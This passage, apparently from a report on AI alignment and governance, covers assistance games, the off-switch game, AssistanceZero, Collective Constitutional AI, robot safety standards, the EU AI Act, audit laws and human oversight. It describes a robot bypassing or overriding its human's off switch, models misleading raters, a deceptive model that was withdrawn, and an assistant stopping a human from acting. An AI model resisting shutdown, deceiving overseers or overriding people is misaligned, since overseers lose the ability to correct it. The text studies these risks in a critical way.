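5. Both players receive the reward. In a longer game, the next round starts from the robot's new estimate.

The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.04 now to gain 3.2 later. Older methods of inferring goals from behaviour assumed that people act as they would if nobody were watching, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting this way is not generally the best way to teach a robot. Someone showing a newcomer how to make coffee also works inefficiently, stopping to explain the steps and point out where the spare supplies are.

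What the robot learns from the human's action depends on what it expects people with other preferences to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this distinctive of these games. If the human is teaching and the robot assumes she is just working, or the reverse, it can draw the wrong conclusion from the same two paperclips.

### When a robot gains by keeping its off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, even without a built-in survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. The robot in the game can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

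Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and she can tell which case applies, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the human knows more about her own preferences than the robot does.

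But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the robot does better by acting without her. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the lower her error rate must be for waiting to be the better choice.

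| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an accurate human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% of the time |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the action is to be bad. If the robot is certain about the goal, waiting gains nothing even when the human is never wrong, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting.

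The robot's deference is therefore conditional, which is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the same calculation would lead a robot that was confident and mistaken to override a competent adult, so the design's safety depends on how accurately the robot estimates its own uncertainty.

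A single error rate is also a simplification. The paper assumes that people err less when more is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called those assumptions typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

More capable machines could make the conditions for deference harder to meet. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, suggests that asking people about the decisions of a far more advanced AI might be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. People would then make more mistakes as the machine became less uncertain. This is a good reason to also have outside rules, such as legal requirements for human oversight, that apply whether or not the machine calculates that deferring is worthwhile.

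### A Minecraft assistant

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, most with about ten possible goals or fewer. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, greatly reduced the computation by using the fact that the human already knows the goal, and their method also allowed for humans who are not perfectly rational. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human player sees the plan of a house, but the AI assistant does not. They share a score that rises by one point for each correct change to a block and falls by one for each wrong change.

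With a standard trial-and-error training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early moves were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to simulate sequences of moves and choose one.

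Training also required a simulated human. The researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and trained a model to imitate them, then added planning so it built about as fast as a real person. They also tried simulated humans that pursued the goal as efficiently as they could, but these predicted real players' moves badly and produced the worst assistants.

With the best simulated human, AssistanceZero cut the number of building actions the human needed from 245 to 179 and built about 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent, and the human still needed 241 actions.

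Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

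The experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, although sixteen people is a small sample. Players also saw a transparent blueprint of the finished house, which guaranteed the theory's main assumption that the human knows the goal. People who want help with a career or a novel rarely know their goal in that much detail.

In one training attempt, the researchers tried to make learning easier by rewarding the assistant only for its own moves, not the human's. They noted that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from acting so that it could do the building itself.

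### Whether people have preferences a machine can learn

Assistance games assume that people act at least roughly in line with their preferences. Many models allow for random errors, with serious errors less likely than minor ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), however, argues that human errors are systematic. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, misjudge small probabilities and give different answers when the wording of a question changes. A machine that treats such an error as a preference will help people repeat it. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish errors from preferences, because the same choices could come from someone pursuing one goal well or the opposite goal badly.

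Better models of people are a partial answer, and the Minecraft results support this. But the model in that work only had to predict how people build a house they can see. Even an accurate prediction of a person's choice does not show whether they would endorse that choice on reflection.

People may have no underlying preference to discover in some choices. A woman deciding between a career abroad and caring for a parent, for example, may have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if values conflict like this, the "true utility function" an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. It grants that these games handle uncertainty better than other approaches, but uncertainty about which function a person has does not include the possibility that she has none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean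 Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but drops the assumption that a single number can rank every outcome. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant would help the woman understand her options and leave the choice to her.

A machine could also satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. This cannot happen in the basic game, where θ never changes, but social media programs suggest that it can happen elsewhere. Russell lists this among the open problems. Forbidding machines to influence preferences would not work, because people's tastes change whenever they learn or try something new. Designers would need a rule that separates acceptable influence from manipulation, and there is no agreed rule.

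Disagreement between people raises a further problem. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a machine serving several people must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi's theorem requires that the machine and the people all have consistent preferences, that the people have the same beliefs, and that the machine respects any preference they hold unanimously. The theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences get, though Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal.

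Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that adding up people's preferences often gives the wrong answer, even when everyone's count equally. For example, most users might enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, while the copyright holders object. The users would outvote the holders, but a fair agreement might give the holders a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead want each AI system to follow norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it would negotiate. They keep Russell's idea that an assistant should not presume to know what its user wants. Under their alternative, someone must still decide who has a stake and what happens if the negotiation fails.

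### How leading models learn instead

Most AI assistants learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues see two faults in this method. A model can get a good rating by misleading the rater, and because raters usually judge one reply at a time, training does little to encourage the model to ask a clarifying question before it answers.

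The Minecraft study proposes, as future work, turning conversation into an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant cannot see, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. A programming assistant would face hidden tests, so it would gain by fixing bugs that the user had not noticed. The study did not include an assistant trained with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when many of the moves are single steps left or right.

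RLHF's critics gained a prominent example in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed that it was deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. Russell said it was about time. He also called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having introduced the term, as InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported from the same interview. This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because his second principle had already rejected the idea of a machine that knows exactly what people want. The cancelled release shows that current training can go badly wrong, but it does not show that an assistance game would have produced a better model.

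### Collective Constitutional AI

In an assistance game, a machine learns one person's wishes from her behaviour. Another way to learn what people want is to ask many of them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic has used to train its Claude models, starts from a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and is then trained on the results. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read the principles and argue about them. The company normally writes the list, but *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write it.

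The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, since such participants had caused problems in a pilot. Participants used the online platform Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

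To choose among these statements, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If one group is twice the size of the other, a statement with 86 per cent support in both groups has the same overall support as one with 99 per cent in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller, but the first scores 0.74 and the second only 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, which gave the public's constitution 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

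The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description would fit a simple vote better, because the scoring method makes it hard for a large group to override a smaller one. However, the method does not give the same protection to a minority whose members are spread across both groups.

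About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test of social bias. The two models scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent) and general knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent), and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. When asked about claims that the moon landing was a hoax, the model trained on the public constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer.

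The constitution probably caused the lower bias, since nothing else differed. The experiment gives weaker evidence that the model did what the public had asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The public also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, which the researchers left to the model.

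The organisers also chose which questions to put to a vote. They removed a proposal that AI should report illegal activity because their chatbot had no way to do so. AI agents that can send messages could report such activity, so the proposal would now deserve a vote.

### The people outside the game

Suppose the human in an assistance game is an office manager who wants accurate invoices at the lowest cost. A well-designed assistant learns this, asks her about unusual cases, accepts her corrections and lets her switch it off. It also does the work of two clerks, and she dismisses them. The assistant has done everything the manager wanted, but the game did not take the clerks' preferences into account.

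A larger game could include the two clerks, but somebody would then have to choose how much weight to give each party's gains and losses. If the company gains 50 from the change and each clerk loses 20, equal weights favour the change by 10. Counting the clerks' losses double produces a deficit of 30. Russell considers it an unsolved question how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people.

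Collective Constitutional AI asked many more people how a chatbot should behave, but not which jobs an employer should give it. A principle such as "be respectful" can shape every reply the model writes to the manager without affecting her decision about the clerks.

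## Standards, impact assessments and approval before use

Most people affected by an AI system, like the two clerks replaced by the assistant, have no influence over its design, so their protection depends on checks that somebody else makes before the system goes into use. An engineer may test it against a technical standard, its owner may study whom it could help or harm, or a public authority may have to approve it. The most exact checks apply to factory robots, because an engineer can calculate how far a robot must stay from a person, but nobody has an equivalent number for a program that ranks job applicants.

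### How close a robot may come to a person

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a working cell. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition did not cover robots that work beside people. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, covered them in 2016. The 2025 edition incorporates that specification and also covers cybersecurity and misuse that an integrator could reasonably foresee.

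One permitted way of working together is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the specification's equation for the minimum distance. With simpler letters, it is

S = H + R + B + M.

H is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. R is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and B is how far it travels while braking. M adds margins for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

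Take a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, the usual design figure, towards a robot arm that is moving at 1 metre a second. The arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, so the person has 0.5 seconds to approach and covers 0.8 metres. The arm moves 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. With margins of 0.15 metres, the minimum distance is

0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 1.25 metres.

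Most of this distance comes from the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 metres a second because of the size of its workspace. In the example above, that assumption would cut the minimum distance to 0.85 metres, and someone who walked in at 1.6 metres a second would reach the arm before it stopped. How well the formula protects people therefore depends on the values the integrator enters.

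*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner and an outer zone. The robot works at full speed while both are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when the person enters the inner one. If the inner zone ended 1.25 metres from the robot and the outer zone at 2.25 metres, the robot would run at half speed when a person stood 1.75 metres away.

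Slowing or stopping a robot costs money. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports on a cell that recalculated the distance ten times a second, so that the stop zone grew when the robot sped up and shrank when it slowed. This was more efficient than a conventional method, but production still took 11 per cent longer than it would have without safety stops. Integrators therefore have a commercial reason to choose optimistic values for walking speed and margins.

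A robot may also touch people if the contact is gentle enough. Under power and force limiting, each region of the body has a maximum force, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how to turn into a speed limit:

v = F ÷ √(k × m).

F is the maximum force and k is the stiffness of the body region. The mass m combines the effective masses of the robot and the body region, and is smaller than either. With illustrative values of F = 140 newtons, k = 25,000 newtons per metre and m = 8 kilograms, the robot's speed limit is about 0.31 metres a second. A body region four times as stiff would halve that limit. The calculation assumes blunt contact, so the integrator must also consider what the robot is holding.

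ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, service robots in places open to the public and household products from Part 1, so patients and shoppers need other safety standards. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition also sets lighter requirements for the control systems of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard.

Humanoid robots break the assumption behind all of these rules that cutting a machine's power makes it safe. A robot arm stops when it loses power, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto somebody. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a 3 by 1.5 metre test cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of its safety system they could certify. A light curtain, which detects anyone who breaks its beams, guarded the open side. When someone crossed it, a safety controller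 sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand still.

Engineers can calculate how often such equipment will fail dangerously. In the Siemens example the researchers used for reference, the detection stage fails dangerously about once in a billion hours. They had no such figure for the robot's response, because it depended on balancing software and a computer with no safety rating. The time a humanoid needs to stop also affects the separation distance. If it takes another half-second to finish its step, a person walking towards it covers another 0.8 metres.

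Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. They mention other researchers' neural network, which predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late, but it gives only a probability, not a certifiable guarantee. For now, the surest way to protect workers is to put the humanoid behind a barrier, which gives up much of the benefit of a machine shaped to fit workplaces built for people.

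### Standards that test a procedure

The best-known standards for AI ethics set no fixed threshold like the 1.25 metres. An organisation meets them by following a procedure, and it largely decides for itself what result is good enough.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineering body whose ethics programme Havens ran, gives design teams a sequence of steps. The team describes how people will use a system, asks the people affected what they value, ranks these values and turns them into requirements that engineers can test. If job applicants say they value fairness, for example, the team might require the system to give every rejected applicant reasons within five days. The standard does not set the number of days, and the team and its managers decide how to rank fairness against cost.

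IEEE 7010, from 2020, resembles Havens's proposal on wellbeing. Developers choose indicators in areas such as health, work and community, collect data on them and use the results to improve the system. They might find, for example, that a scheduling program saves an employer money but makes the staff sleep worse. But IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, so the employer could keep using the program without breaking any rule.

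ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023, requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, which gives customers more assurance than its own word. But the certificate covers the management system, not the performance of any one product. Two companies could both be certified even if one tolerated ten times as many wrongful rejections from its hiring software as the other.

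Procedural standards are still useful when nobody knows what threshold to set. They make a team consider harms it might have ignored, and they leave records of who knew about a problem and when. But a company can follow every step and still deploy a harmful system.

### A hiring tool goes through an impact assessment

An impact assessment applies this kind of procedure to one system in one setting. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required government departments to make such assessments since 2020. The EU's AI Act includes a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in 2024 to accompany its treaty on AI.

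| | Canada | EU AI Act | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the assessment | Federal departments that automate or partly automate decisions about people | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance | Any government or company that chooses to |
| What goes in | Answers about the system, the decision, the data and the safeguards | How and how long the organisation will use the system, who is affected, the risks, human oversight and complaints | The context, the views of affected people, and ratings of each possible harm |
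| What comes out | A published impact level from I to IV, with duties attached | A notification to the national supervisory authority | A plan to reduce the harms |
| Legal force | Binding on departments | Binding once the high-risk duties apply | Voluntary |

Imagine that a Canadian department receives 4,000 applications for 50 clerical posts. It wants a program to score them and reject the lower half, and it goes through these steps:

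1. Staff answer questions about the program's purpose, its data and how seriously its decisions affect people. The answers earn points for risk. The department reports that the decisions affect people's livelihoods and that the program learned from past hiring, and it ends up with 56 per cent of the possible points. This puts the program in Level III, which runs from 51 to 75 per cent.
2. Staff answer further questions about safeguards, such as whether they consulted anyone, tested the data for bias and set up a way to appeal. If they earn at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, they may take 15 per cent off the risk score. That brings it below 50 per cent, so the program moves to Level II.
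3. The level determines the duties. At both levels, the department needs an outside expert's review and has to notify applicants and explain decisions to them. At Level III, a person must make the final decision. At Level II, the program may reject applicants without direct human involvement.
4. The department publishes the result before it starts using the program.

The second step is weak because the department scores its own safeguards, and a good enough score removes the most important one, a human decision on each rejection. The 2,000 people the program would reject have no right to challenge the score. Publication helps because journalists and unions can read the answers, but they would have to find the mistake themselves.

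The EU's assessment would cover the same program at a city council but generally not at a private retailer, because the duty does not extend to most private employers. A retailer's rejected applicants need protection just as much. HUDERIA could cover both. It rates each harm by its scale, scope, likelihood and how easily someone could reverse it, which can reveal problems that a points system misses. One rejection is a setback, but if most large employers in a town buy the same program, a person it marks down may have nowhere else to apply. However, the method is voluntary, so the retailer could choose not to use it.

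### The EU AI Act and its new timetable

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) describes it as a pyramid with four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The table divides the high-risk tier in two because the duties for each part now start on different dates.

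| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, and apps that create fake nude images of people | A ban | February 2025, but 2 December 2026 for the apps |
| High risk, listed uses | Hiring, credit scoring, policing | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and a check before sale | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
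| High risk, regulated products | AI safety parts in lifts or toys | Much the same, as part of the product's existing safety check | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Nothing specific | None |

Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have had separate duties since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic" risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for banned uses, and €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of the high-risk duties.

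The maker of a hiring tool carries out the "check before sale" itself. It manages the risks, examines its training data, writes the technical documentation and then declares that the product complies. It adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in an EU database. An outside body may examine some biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, but most of the listed uses rely on the maker's declaration. The authorities can inspect the tool later and order the maker to withdraw it. Employers also have duties, including telling workers before they use a high-risk system on them.

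Companies had argued that they could not prepare for the original dates because the European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into tests. The complaint was fair, but the delay means that until December 2027 an employer may use a hiring tool that has met none of the high-risk requirements. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. Tools already on sale by then can also be exempt from most of the requirements unless their makers change the design significantly, though those that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline.

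Kandasamy, an independent researcher, examined 32 AI governance frameworks, including the Act, and found none with an enforceable limit on the total harm that automation does to employment or incomes. The Act classifies hiring software as high risk, but this classification concerns how the software treats each applicant, so a company could comply with every requirement and still eliminate thousands of jobs.

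That gap is real, but a product safety law is not necessarily the way to fill it. No single product causes mass unemployment, and an inspector who examines one hiring tool cannot tell how many jobs the economy will lose. Kandasamy proposes a single welfare index that multiplies scores for people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability. In his simulation, AI agents that learned by trial and error found a way to satisfy the index with a lot of automation and little redistribution, the opposite of what he intended. He concludes that the index would need a separate minimum for redistribution. Russell's warning about incomplete objectives therefore also applies to regulators.

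### What happened when New York City required audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women, the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although it might face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws.

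For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer can decide that its tool merely informs a recruiter and that it therefore has nothing to publish. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing is breaking the law, has no tool, or has decided that the law does not apply.

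The published results are also a poor guide to the unpublished ones, because an employer whose tool did badly in a private test had the strongest reason to stop using it, redefine it or keep quiet. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the new audits. They found that the law did not clearly define the tools or an independent auditor, so the companies involved largely chose the definitions themselves. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed.

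Enforcement was also weak. The city waited for complaints, but applicants rarely know that a program rejected them. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

The findings show that an audit law needs a definition that employers cannot interpret to exempt themselves, a public list of the tools in use, and inspectors who look for breaches without waiting for complaints. They do not show that audits are useless, since most employers seem never to have published one. The EU's Act has higher fines and a database of high-risk systems, which should help. But it lets a maker argue that a tool on the high-risk list performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no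 significant risk. The maker must record and register that claim, and cannot make it for a tool that profiles people, as most programs that rank applicants do.

### American proposals to approve frontier models

In the United States, the debate about approval before use has focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models (Roll Call). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December the administration was in effect already approving models before release. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

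Three serious bills were pending in Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released earlier in the year would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years.

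Trahan's FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. The version that she and Obernolte introduced in July defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This threshold is easy to check, but it will miss a growing number of dangerous models as developers learn to train them with less computing power. That version also defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, which relies on independent organisations to test models and sets no binding federal safety standards.

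The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, also relies on independent testers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a licensing system like those for new medicines. The developer would have to show that a model is acceptable before anyone uses it, whereas a power to block requires the government to notice the danger and act in time.

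Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Internal use matters because a company could hand much of its research to a model that the public never sees. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies would also face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

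AI companies support some of this. In September, an OpenAI executive endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A company that helps write the rules it must follow has an obvious conflict of interest, but it also knows more than most legislators about how its models fail.

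All three bills depend on someone being able to do the testing well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem in its review of OpenAI's earlier proposal for federal rules, which gave a central role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute argued that the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allowed. It also questioned the plan to build a private testing industry from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to test, government testers might be faster and more independent. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, but only if the government can hire enough skilled people.

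Testers have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Someone inspecting a robot can time how long it takes to stop and measure distances, but if an evaluator tries and fails to make a model help with a cyberattack, the model may be safe or the evaluator may have missed a method that works. A licence based on such tests would show only that the model passed the tests evaluators thought to run, so the government would have to keep testing it after release.

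Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, a long time when developers release new models within weeks of each other. But the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Until the Act's testing began, the Secretary would have to decide when to use this power based largely on evidence from existing reviews, outside researchers and the developers themselves.

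## Human oversight of AI decisions

Tests before release cannot find every fault, so lawmakers also want someone to catch mistakes an AI system makes in use. Human oversight means assigning a person who can understand, correct, override or stop the system. Whether this protects anyone depends on the conditions that person works in and on how well people judge a machine's advice, which experiments suggest they often do badly.

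### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim, and a reviewer has to approve every recommendation. She needs the claimant's file as well as the program's score, because she cannot see from the score that a payslip is missing. She also needs to know the benefit rules and the kinds of claim on which the program tends to fail. She needs the authority to overrule the program without asking permission. Even with that authority, she cannot realistically reject a recommendation if her manager treats every override as a delay.

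Time is the easiest condition to check. If the program makes 2,000 recommendations a day and she works for seven hours, she has

7 × 3,600 ÷ 2,000 = 12.6 seconds

for each one, which is enough to read a name and a score. If a proper review takes five minutes, she can complete 84 a day, and the office would need 24 reviewers to cover them all. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, made the same point about real overseers, who have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

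Approving each decision, often called having a "human in the loop", is one kind of oversight. Another is to let a program decide while a reviewer monitors it and can step in ("human on the loop"). If a program decides 2,000 claims a day and gets 5 per cent wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day. A reviewer who reads 84 files a day at random will see about four of them, which doesn't help the other 96 claimants. But after five days she will have seen about 21 mistakes, perhaps enough to notice that most involve self-employed people and to have the program corrected.

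"Human in command" means that people decide where to use AI at all. The head of a claims office, for example, might let a program approve claims but never refuse them. If the program would have refused 80 claims a day, one reviewer could then spend about five minutes on each of those. This would help claimants more than telling the reviewer to be careful with 2,000 files, but she usually has no power to make that decision.

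### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the requirement does not apply to uses such as hiring until December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | The maker designs the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | What counts as effective |
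| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee | How much risk may remain |
| 14(3) | The measures match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The maker builds them in, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or both | How many reviewers the deployer needs |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits, and can monitor it for faults | How much training that takes |
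| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Which explanations help |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Whether they suffer for doing so |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | What a safe state is for each system |
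| 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, two competent people separately confirm it | When national or EU law may drop the rule |

The five abilities in paragraph 4 apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives makers room to argue about each one. The stop button is the firmest of the five because, unlike shutdown in the off-switch game, it does not depend on the machine deferring to a human. The two-person rule in paragraph 5 is just as concrete, but lawmakers can waive it if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

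The Act's mention of automation bias is unusual because it brings a psychological finding into product law. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examined the legal implications, noted that the Act requires providers to *enable awareness* of the bias. A provider might meet that duty with a warning in the manual, even if reviewers kept approving everything. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision, so an inspector would have to argue that 12.6 seconds makes oversight ineffective or leaves the reviewer without support.

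### When a signature does not count

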